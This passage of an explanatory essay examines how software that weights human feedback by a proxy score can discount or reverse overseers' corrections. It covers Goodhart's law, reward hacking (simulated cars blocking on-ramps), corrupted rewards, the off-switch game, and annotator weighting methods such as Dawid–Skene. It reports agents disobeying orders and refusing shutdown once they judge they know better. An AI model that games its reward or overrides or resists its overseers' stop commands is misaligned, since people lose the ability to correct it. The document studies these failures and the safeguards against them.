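| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Grading Ruth by the score is better than ignoring her when r is positive and worse when r is negative, because the software then treats her reports as meaning the opposite of what she meant.

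### Three actions

Suppose the software has learned its weights and the robot faces three new options. Action x is a dash that clips the sideboard, y is a fairly quick route that avoids it, and z is a slow and very careful route. The last three columns give M + rU, the total the software compares.

| Action | M | U | V | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
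| y | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The household would choose y, which has the highest V. The software ranks x above y when 3 − 4r is greater than 2 + r, that is, when r is below 0.2. So x can win even when Ruth's weight is positive. At r = 0.1, the software counts her objection to x at a tenth of its strength, and x wins by 2.6 to 2.1.

At r = −0.5, the software treats her objection to x as a recommendation. She rates x at −4, and the software multiplies this by −0.5, so x gains two points. Her favourite, z, loses one point.

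The result depends heavily on what people report. Suppose Ruth judged each trip as a whole, so that her reports reflected V and both her a and her b were 1. Her weight would be 1 + r, which is never negative. Combined with Ben's reports, the total would be (2 + r)M + (1 + r)U, and the software would choose y unless r fell below −0.75. Score-based trust most heavily discounts people who report only what the score omits, as a button for scratches invites them to do.

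### From harmless to reversed

If the score is complete, V is simply M, and a low weight for Ruth costs the household nothing.

Leaving a value out of the score is mostly harmless if that value rises and falls with the score. If the quickest routes through a house happen to run well away from the furniture, Ruth will usually approve of fast trips, and the software will trust her feedback. The weight it gives her feedback then depends on the layout of the house, and could change if somebody moved a piece of furniture.

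If the two are uncorrelated, Ruth is silenced. Her reports do not predict the score, so they get no weight, however accurate they are.

If the score conflicts with what Ruth values, the software reverses her feedback, as REPaIR does. Stop commands are an extreme case, since a stopped machine usually adds nothing more to its score. A designer can prevent the reversal by keeping weights at or above zero, as in Sridharan's method, but the software would then ignore Ruth instead.

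### When training weakens the correlation

A correlation that looks safe at first may not last. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it their target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the usual pattern in language models. Early in training, high reward correlates with real quality, but further training leads the model to unfamiliar outputs whose reward depends mostly on superficial features.

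Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this pattern to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, and call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

In a traffic simulation used by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But when they trained a few self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps sat still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In a simulation of diabetes care, where the proxy put too much emphasis on the cost of insulin,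 it fell from about −73,000 to −599,000. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward in all five of their test environments, including one with a language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not grade any feedback sources, but it is easy to add one to the traffic example. Suppose a driver complains whenever the wait on the ramp is long. In normal traffic, those complaints come when average speed is low, so software that grades people by average speed will give the driver a positive weight. Once the cars start blocking the ramps, the complaints come when average speed is high, and the driver's weight turns negative. If the software had fixed the weight before training, the complaints would still count as a warning. Updating weights continually is usually an improvement because people's reliability changes, but here it would remove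 the warning when it was needed. In the three-action example, too, the correlation between M and U across x, y and z alone is about −0.85, so software that learned its weights from those three actions would give Ruth a negative weight.

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. Write ρ for the correlation between the score and the target under that policy. They prove that:

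gain in V ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in M − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The gains are in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the agent has moved from the situations and actions that are usual under the base policy. A rise in the score guarantees a rise in the target only if the score's rise is large compared with that distance. In the diabetes simulation, the best version of the penalty raised the true reward to about −48,000, close to the −43,000 the agent reached when trained on the true reward. The results were weaker in a pandemic simulation, where the best version raised the true reward only from −12.3 to −10.2, compared with −2.7 when the agent was trained on the true reward. For Ruth, such a penalty would help keep the robot where her weight was still positive, although the score would still omit scratches.

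### How bad can it get?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Their analysis assumes that the gap is independent of the goal, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

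One of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases fits the two-teacher model. Suppose M and U follow bell curves, so that extreme values are very rare. Among options with M above a high threshold m, V averages about (1 + r)m. Even at r = −0.5, raising the score still raises the target, at half the rate. But within that group, the score is a poor guide to which option is better. At r = 0, the correlation between M and V is 0.71 across all options and only 0.26 among those with M above 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the target still improves.

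This is worse for the weights. Suppose that r = 0.5 and the robot has become good enough for every trip to score above 3. If the software grades people by correlation, Ben's weight stays at 1 and Ruth's falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If it uses covariance, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but the estimates become unreliable. With 20 graded trips, the probability that Ruth's weight comes out negative by chance rises from about 1% to about 25%.

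In the other case, extreme gaps are much more common, and the largest occur with the lowest values of the goal. An exceptional score is then probably due to the gap. As the threshold m rises, the average value of the goal falls towards its minimum, in proportion to 1/m raised to the power b − 1, where b describes how quickly extreme gaps become rare. If b is 3, doubling the threshold cuts that average to a quarter. For example, a household robot's fastest trips might all involve knocking something over.

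Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers can't know in advance which case they are in, because finding the breaking point would require a mathematical description of the true goal, which they lack. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how hard developers optimize. Calling it the default is a judgment, since the proofs they rely on cover only particular distributions. But their point about the breaking point also applies to the weights, which come from M. If Ruth is the only person reporting on U, her reports are the household's best warning that the score has diverged from the target, and the software is already giving them less weight.

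Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a fixed reward based on outcomes will do worse than one acting at random. To avoid this, the designer would have to specify a safe outcome and a great many alternatives in case the first was impossible, which could take more information than anyone could supply. Limiting the agent's ability can make even a crude reward useful, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

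Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a scratched sideboard is bad would learn nothing about a scratched table. A second theorem lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, which is still a pessimistic picture of how people's values work. The theory also assumes that the designer sets the reward once, before the agent learns about its surroundings. They suggest updating the reward from feedback as a possible solution, which would mean giving up this last assumption. A robot that collects feedback but uses the reward to grade it would still be in the situation their theorems describe.

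### Luck

Weights can also go wrong by chance, especially when many people are each scored on only a few trials. Suppose 100 people teach the robot and none of them affects its speed. Each person's weight is based on four trips, and trip times vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, so the four-trip averages have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The best of 100 such averages is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean, so the luckiest teacher will seem to save about 12.5 seconds a trip and the unluckiest will seem to add about as much. A method that allows negative weights would then reverse the unluckiest teacher's advice.

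*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a general rule for this kind of selection. When someone picks the best of N candidates by a noisy measure, the apparent gain grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N). The share of that gain that is real is fixed, and equals the square of the correlation between the measure and the quality it is supposed to capture. If the 100 teachers did differ, with true effects that also had a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the share would be one half. The top teacher would seem to save about 18 seconds but really save about 9.

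REPaIR is particularly weak here because it keeps only the best return for each action. A single trip when every door happened to be open can raise that return, and later trips never lower it.

More trials would fix the problem of luck. With 100 trips per person, the luckiest of the useless teachers would seem to save only 2.5 seconds. But more trials wouldn't correct an omission. They would bring Ruth's estimated weight closer to r, so if r is negative, the software would have stronger evidence for doing the opposite of what she says.

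Some people may also try to earn a high weight. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, a 2026 paper, lists an "adversarial" variant of Goodhart's law, in which someone deliberately exploits the gap between a measure and what it should match. In the household, a teacher could gain influence by approving of every fast trip and then use that influence for something else.

### Learning from a reward that may be wrong

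*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies whether a cleverer agent could work out for itself that its reward was faulty. In its framework, each state has a true reward, which the agent never sees, and an observed reward, which may differ from it. A "corruption function" turns the true reward into the observed one, and can represent a broken sensor or a badly designed reward. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot learns that it gets the maximum reward whenever it stands there.

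Their first result is negative. They measure failure by *regret*, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the truth from the start. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image:

1. Take any world in which true rewards lie between 0 and 1.
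2. Build a second world in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its value in the first.
3. Choose the corruption in the second world so that the observed rewards are identical in both.
4. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves in the same way in each.
5. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

The shower robot could suspect the shower's reward and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the reward for cakes is the corrupt one. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite this paper when they say that REPaIR needs a correct reward function. They also borrow its corruption function, but apply it to the teacher's feedback instead of the reward. This is a legitimate way to make the problem solvable, but it assumes that the error is in the teacher's feedback.

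Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier. They limited the number of corrupt states, assumed that most states had a fairly high true reward, and let the agent reach any state and stay there. They tested an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, instead of trying to maximize it. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent's worst-case regret still approaches 0.99 per step, where 1 would mean missing all the available reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence that could contradict an inflated reward.

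A *quantilising* agent is a partial remedy that needs no extra information. It picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the highest. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid with one corrupt tile. A standard Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on that tile and averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of about 0.01. With four good tiles on the grid, quantilising agents earned a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, they earned 0.05 to 0.38, and results varied widely between runs. The method needs good options to outnumber bad ones, which may not be true if most fast routes scratch something.

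The stronger remedy is to let the agent learn about one state while it is in another. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is worth so much. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. If at most q states distort what the agent observes, it can learn the true reward of every state, provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, it takes the majority answer, which is correct because at most q of the observations are distorted. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

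Ruth's comments can provide this kind of cross-check, because she can judge a trip through the dining room after the robot has left it. If the software discounts her comments whenever they contradict the reward, the robot loses that check. But even if the robot used all her comments, the theorem would not guarantee success, because it covers errors that depend on where the agent is, such as a sensor that fails in the shower. Everitt and colleagues note that mistaken human judgments probably need different assumptions. A reward formula that omits scratches omits them in every room, so consulting it from more places would repeat the same error.

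## Should an agent defer to an overseer whose corrections lower its score?

If the robot misjudges Ruth's feedback about scratches, it may ruin a sideboard. Misjudging her when she shouts "stop" could do far more harm, because people tend to give that order when something is already going wrong, and some damage is irreversible. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. They have studied when an agent built to serve a person would have reason to obey her, and the answer depends largely on how often it expects her to be wrong.

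### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the basic model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for a person. She knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot has only a rough idea. The robot's aim is to do as well as possible for her. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, and she gets whatever the action is worth.
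- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and she either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the overseer never makes a mistake, so she allows good actions and stops bad ones. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets the full value of every good action and avoids the loss from every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can never do better by bypassing her, and that waiting is strictly best if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, because waiting has no penalty in the model and avoids the loss in the remaining 1% of cases.

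This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain what the action is worth learns nothing from her decision, so it has reason to wait only if she will always decide correctly. Conventional agents are in this position because they treat their reward function as certain.

### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability q, the options are worth:

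- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q

The first term in the last line comes from good actions she allows, and the second from bad actions she allows by mistake. Deferring is worth 6 if she is always right and 1 if she is right half the time. It is worth more than acting as long as q is below 0.4.

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only to someone whose error rate, q, is lower than the probability that the action is bad. If the robot were 90% sure the action was good, q would have to be below 0.1.

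Unequal stakes can make the threshold much lower. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

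An overseer who wrongly stops many good actions can still be worth deferring to if she catches the bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a person whose error rates can differ for good and bad actions. In its worked example, someone who catches every bad action is worth deferring to until she wrongly stops two-thirds of the good ones.

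### How the score affects q

In the off-switch game, the robot treats a stop as evidence that the action is bad, so the game is not circular in itself. The circularity arises when the robot needs a value for q. Nobody knows exactly how often Ruth is wrong, so the designers might have software estimate it from her past decisions.

Suppose every action the robot proposes would save time, but 40% of them would also do enough damage to be worth −10 overall. The score records only time, so allowing an action always raises it. Software that grades Ruth by the score will therefore log each approval as correct and each stop as an error.

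| Overseer | Actions stopped | True q | Logged q | True value of deferring | Value the software calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40% | 0 | 0.40 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | 41% | 0.05 | 0.41 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0.40 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The software gives its highest rating to someone who never stops anything. If Ruth is always right, it calculates that deferring to her is no better than acting without her. If she is wrong even 5% of the time, it stops deferring to her, although her oversight is worth nearly three times as much as acting alone.

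The same log would also make the robot more confident in its own actions, since every action it completed raised the score, so it would tolerate a lower error rate from Ruth. Once the robot stops asking her, she makes no more decisions that could improve her record.

### Robots that judge each order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. In each round she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. Her preferences are weights on *features* of the actions, such as how long they take. The robot can see the features but must infer the weights.

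Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that follows every order, and call the difference in average reward the *autonomy advantage*. They prove that if the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, the advantage is never negative, and is positive if she makes mistakes. To gain anything, the robot must sometimes disobey. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

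They then simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right list, and still did better than blindly obedient robots. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could serve the person worse than a robot that simply did as she said.

For example, suppose the household robot has three routes, taking 60, 80 and 100 seconds, and trip time is the only feature in its model. Ruth orders the 80-second route because it is the only one that avoids the furniture, and avoiding the furniture is the omitted value, U. That route isn't the best under any weight on time, since someone who prefers shorter trips would choose 60 seconds and someone who prefers longer ones would choose 100. The robot can therefore explain her order only as a mistake, and it won't follow the order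 however often she repeats it.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features:

1. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation.
2. It checks whether its model, fitted to each order on its own, would have led it to choose the same action.
3. If the model often fails this test, the robot concludes that something is missing and goes on obeying.

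The test raised the robot's reward when features were missing and didn't lower it when none were. Orders that the robot can't explain count as evidence against its model under this test, but as evidence against Ruth under score-based trust. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

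### When the fault is in the machine

Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the test can fail if the robot doesn't distinguish between two actions whose difference matters to the person. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. The off-switch game is based on this approach.) Suppose the robot records "dining room" whether it passes well clear of the sideboard or scrapes it. If Ruth keeps ordering it to pass well clear, its model will seem to predict her perfectly, so the robot will pass the test. It may then scrape the sideboard on every trip.

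In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and the person knows which case it is. The robot has the correct reward function 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, a programmer has put a plus instead of a minus, so the robot calculates the −50 as +54.

The robot can infer from her orders which case it is in, but this doesn't help a faulty robot, whose reward function rates the risky action higher in both. The robot therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5 points per game. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05. Adding a stop command makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty reward function also rates stopping as the worse choice.

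If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the stop command, the person can order the safe action and stop any robot that starts on the risky one. This earns 1 point in 90% of games and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9. Carey warns that hard-coding may not be enough if the robot can gain by avoiding situations where the command works. The paper recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. Such a module wouldn't need to estimate q, so a poor record of past stops could not weaken it.

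### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might prefer to learn from them and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, develops this into an objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty to make it defer.

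Arbital describes an agent that is unsure which of three goals is right. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers reaching for the off switch, and concludes that the first goal must be wrong. The other two are now equally likely. Suppose that a compromise between them would be worth 4, and that people, who know the right goal, would achieve 7 without the agent. Shutting down is then better than carrying on. But if the agent could first learn the right goal by observing people, it might achieve 10, and it would have a reason to refuse the shutdown.

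Once the agent has learned all it can, any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer. It weights each goal by its probability and pursues the average, just as it would pursue a fixed goal. If its starting assumptions were wrong, that average may be far from what people want. An agent that could foresee this outcome might stop deferring well before it finished learning.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the comic example of an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips. Likewise, a household robot could be very unsure how much Ruth values speed, yet never consider that she might mind scratches.

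Vendrov (2022) argues in *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* that researchers should give this objection less weight. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano traces the dispute to the need for a learning method that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Designers still need one because uncertainty does not by itself make an agent corrigible once it has seen all the evidence. If they had such a method, a fully informed agent would no longer need correcting. Many researchers think it is very hard to find, and they want corrigibility as a safeguard in case nobody does.

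Even flawless behaviour may not reveal what someone wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer when every action that suits one goal also suits another. Suppose two routes are equally fast and one crosses a rug. Ruth, who cares about the rug, always goes around it, while someone who didn't care would do so half the time. If the robot starts by assigning equal probability to both attitudes, seeing her go around once raises the probability that she cares from one-half to only two-thirds. More trips would help, but if both kinds of person always took the same route, the robot could never tell them apart by watching.

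In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about agents that care what people want, comparing them to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner tells it to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, especially if people can show how worried they are. An agent that took this evidence seriously would often prefer to shut down.

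How seriously the agent takes a correction depends on q. In the worked example, the robot starts with a 40% probability that the action is bad. If it knows that Ruth is wrong only 5% of the time, her stop raises that probability to 93%. If it uses the logged value of 0.41, her stop raises the probability only to 49%, and the robot still expects to gain by going ahead. An agent with a fair estimate of q would behave as Thorstad expects, but one that grades Ruth by the score would give her warning much less weight.

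### What obedience costs

A robot that obeys every correction also obeys mistaken ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. In the worked example, obeying someone who is wrong half the time is worth 1, while ignoring her is worth 2.

Even a perfectly rational person can give a bad order if the machine knows something that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that helps someone delete files. She knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code,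 and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

In this case, better communication can remove the conflict. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the overseer everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always letting the overseer decide. Partial communication is less reliable, and can even mean that the assistant does best by deferring less often.

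Other researchers accept the losses from mistaken orders. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an assistant five separate objectives in order of priority. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The task comes last, with a weight so small that no gain on it can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a single round this assistant always waits for the person, however often she is wrong. It would wait even at q = 0.5, giving up a point in the worked example. Because its decision to wait doesn't depend on q, it would keep deferring to Ruth even if it gave her a low rating.

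Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an obedient assistant can leave people worse off and a disobedient one can leave them better off. This design protects Ruth's authority, but the proof that it benefits people assumes that she switches the assistant off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutting down. The proof also assumes that shutting down is not harmful on average, which might not be true of a car on a motorway.

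*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates the stop command from the person's other preferences, by sending the two as distinct parts of one message. Under the "non-Archimedean" utilities in its title, no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one, much as in Nayebi's ranking.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent that is already trying to do what a person wants, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The paper offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept being shut down. A robot scored only on trip times, and not on scratches, could then still obey Ruth's stop command.

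Thorstad objects that designs of this general kind can carry a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. For example, a method by Cullen and colleagues trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a small grid world where an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, an agent trained this way chooses between the two lengths at random and so collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad argues that designers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before deciding whether the added safety is worth this loss.

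Any such safety tax depends on how designers measure performance. Only coins matter in the grid world, so losing them is a real loss. But a designer who measured the tax by trip time would also count Ruth's detour as a loss, although it leaves the household better off.

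## Can annotators be graded by known answers or by agreement instead?

A robot deciding whether to obey Ruth needs to estimate how often she is wrong, and its estimate will be bad if it relies on a score that omits what she cares about. Crowdsourcing platforms need the same kind of estimate for their annotators, but usually have no score to base it on. They pay large numbers of strangers to label pictures and texts, some of whom click at random to collect the money. A platform can find these annotators by asking questions it already knows the answers to, or by comparing different annotators' answers.

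### Known-answer questions

In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues describe two ways to use questions with known answers. In a qualification test, workers answer them before starting the real work. In a hidden test, the platform mixes them into the work without telling workers which they are. Many workers refuse to take an unpaid qualification test, while a hidden test means paying for answers the platform already has. Zheng and colleagues warn that neither test necessarily improves the final labels.

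A short test is also imprecise. On ten questions, an annotator who is right 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight right, and one who is right 80% of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting six or fewer.

The most developed version of this approach is Roger Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts use to combine expert opinions on quantities such as the failure rate of a valve. Each expert answers some *seed questions*, whose true values the analyst knows, as well as the questions of interest. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The model then grades the expert on two things:

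- Calibration measures whether the true values fall where the expert's percentages imply. With 20 seed questions, about one should fall below the low value, nine on each side of the middle value, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
- Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges.

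The expert's weight is the product of the two, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. In practice, calibration affects the weight far more because it varies so much. If two of the 20 true values fall below the expert's ranges and two fall above, the calibration score is about 0.6. With five below and five above, it is about 0.0001.

Colson and Cooke tested the model in 2017 on 33 studies by setting the weights with most of the seed questions and checking them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. On the held-out questions it was somewhat less well calibrated but about twice as informative. This is good evidence that performance on some factual questions predicts performance on similar ones, but weaker evidence about the questions the studies were commissioned to answer, because the answers to those rarely become known.

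### Estimating the answers and the annotators together

Often there is no answer key to grade annotators against. Dawid and Skene proposed a solution in 1979, when they wanted to work out patients' true responses from conflicting records. They could have graded the people who kept the records if they had known the true responses, or inferred the responses if they had known the grades, but they had neither. Their method starts with a guess at the responses or the grades, then uses each to improve the other.

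Suppose several people label photographs of furniture "scratched" or "sound". In Dawid and Skene's model, each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each label for each true answer. This one uses numbers from an example by Zheng and colleagues:

| True answer | Labels it "scratched" | Labels it "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Scratched | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sound | 0.3 | 0.7 |

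The matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure, because it separates people who miss scratches from people who imagine them. To estimate the matrices, the software usually starts from the majority vote and alternates between two steps, which are the two halves of expectation-maximization:

- In the E-step, it uses the current matrices to calculate the probability that each photo shows a scratch.
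- In the M-step, it uses those probabilities to recalculate each annotator's matrix and the overall share of scratched photos.

For example, suppose half the photos show scratches and three annotators all have the matrix above. Two of them label a photo "scratched" and the third labels it "sound". The probability of these labels is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the photo is scratched and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if it is sound. The E-step therefore gives the photo a 67% chance of being scratched. In the M-step, the photo counts as 0.67 of a scratched photo and 0.33 of a sound one in each annotator's record. The software repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

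Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that the calculation depends on the assumption that each annotator's label is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if that is true.

### How much one vote is worth

If an annotator has the same accuracy, p, on both kinds of photo, each label multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the E-step becomes a weighted vote in which each annotator's weight is:

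weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five annotators at 60% have a combined weight of 2.03, so one at 90% narrowly outvotes them. If the 90% annotator says "scratched" and the other five say "sound", the photo has a 54% chance of being scratched, assuming both answers were equally likely at the start.

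Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right 20% of the time gets −1.39. If that person also labels the photo "sound", the chance that it is scratched rises to 83%. Policy Shaping uses the same arithmetic, with the teacher's consistency C in place of p.

These weights treat every photo as equally hard. GLAD, a method from 2009, also estimates how easy each photo is. It sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + e^(−dq)), where q is the annotator's ability and d is the photo's easiness. An annotator with an ability of 1 labels a photo with an easiness of 2 correctly 88% of the time and one with an easiness of 0.5 correctly 62% of the time. A mistake on a blurry photo therefore lowers the annotator's rating less than a mistake on a clear one.

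### Why three annotators are enough

Grading people without an answer key may seem impossible, but a simple case shows how it works. Suppose each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds of photo and their errors are independent. Let e = 2p − 1, so that a perfect annotator has an e of 1 and a guesser has an e of 0. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = e₁ × e₂

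Suppose Clara agrees with Dev on 74% of photos and with Elsa on 66%, while Dev and Elsa agree on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of Clara's e is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her e is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation, which doesn't require anyone to check the photos, gives 80% for Dev and 70% for Elsa.

With only Clara and Dev, we would have one equation and two unknowns. Agreement on 74% of photos would fit accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%.

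In the full model, each annotator has one error rate for scratched photos and another for sound ones, and the share of scratched photos is also unknown. K annotators therefore give 2K + 1 unknowns, while the frequencies of the possible label patterns give 2^K − 1 independent numbers. Two annotators give five unknowns but only three numbers, and three annotators give seven of each. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, describe how to estimate the rates from three or more annotators, provided that they are better or worse than guessing and make errors independently. Two annotators are enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of positive cases, because each group gives three numbers, which makes six for the four error rates and two shares.

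But the solution is still ambiguous, because 0.64 has two square roots. If Clara's e is −0.8, her accuracy is 10%, Dev's is 20% and Elsa's is 30%, and the true answer to every photo is reversed. If 30% of the photos were scratched under the original solution, 70% are scratched under this one. Both solutions predict the same labels, so collecting more labels can never show which is correct.

An extra assumption is needed to settle the direction. Hanada and Futami suggest picking one annotator and assuming that this person is more likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the majority vote, which favours the solution in which most annotators are better than chance.

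The reward-based estimator that rated Ruth had the same ambiguity, which it resolved using the policy that the robot had learned from reward. Dawid and Skene's method can resolve it without a reward, but only by relying on the majority.

### Truth discovery

Database researchers have a similar problem when websites contradict one another, and they call their solutions *truth discovery*. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain the principle these methods share: a source earns trust by providing true information, and information counts as true if trusted sources support it.

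Their example has three sources that disagree about politicians' birthplaces. Two list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and one lists Hawaii. A majority vote gives Kenya, but truth discovery can give Hawaii. The sources list three different birthplaces for Gandhi but only two for each of the other five politicians, so the log-odds weights above apply to those five. The source that lists Hawaii agrees with the majority on four of them and gets a weight of 1.39. One of the Kenya sources also agrees on four and gets the same weight, while the other agrees on only two and gets −0.41. Kenya's total is therefore 0.98, which is less than Hawaii's 1.39, so the weighted vote gives Hawaii.

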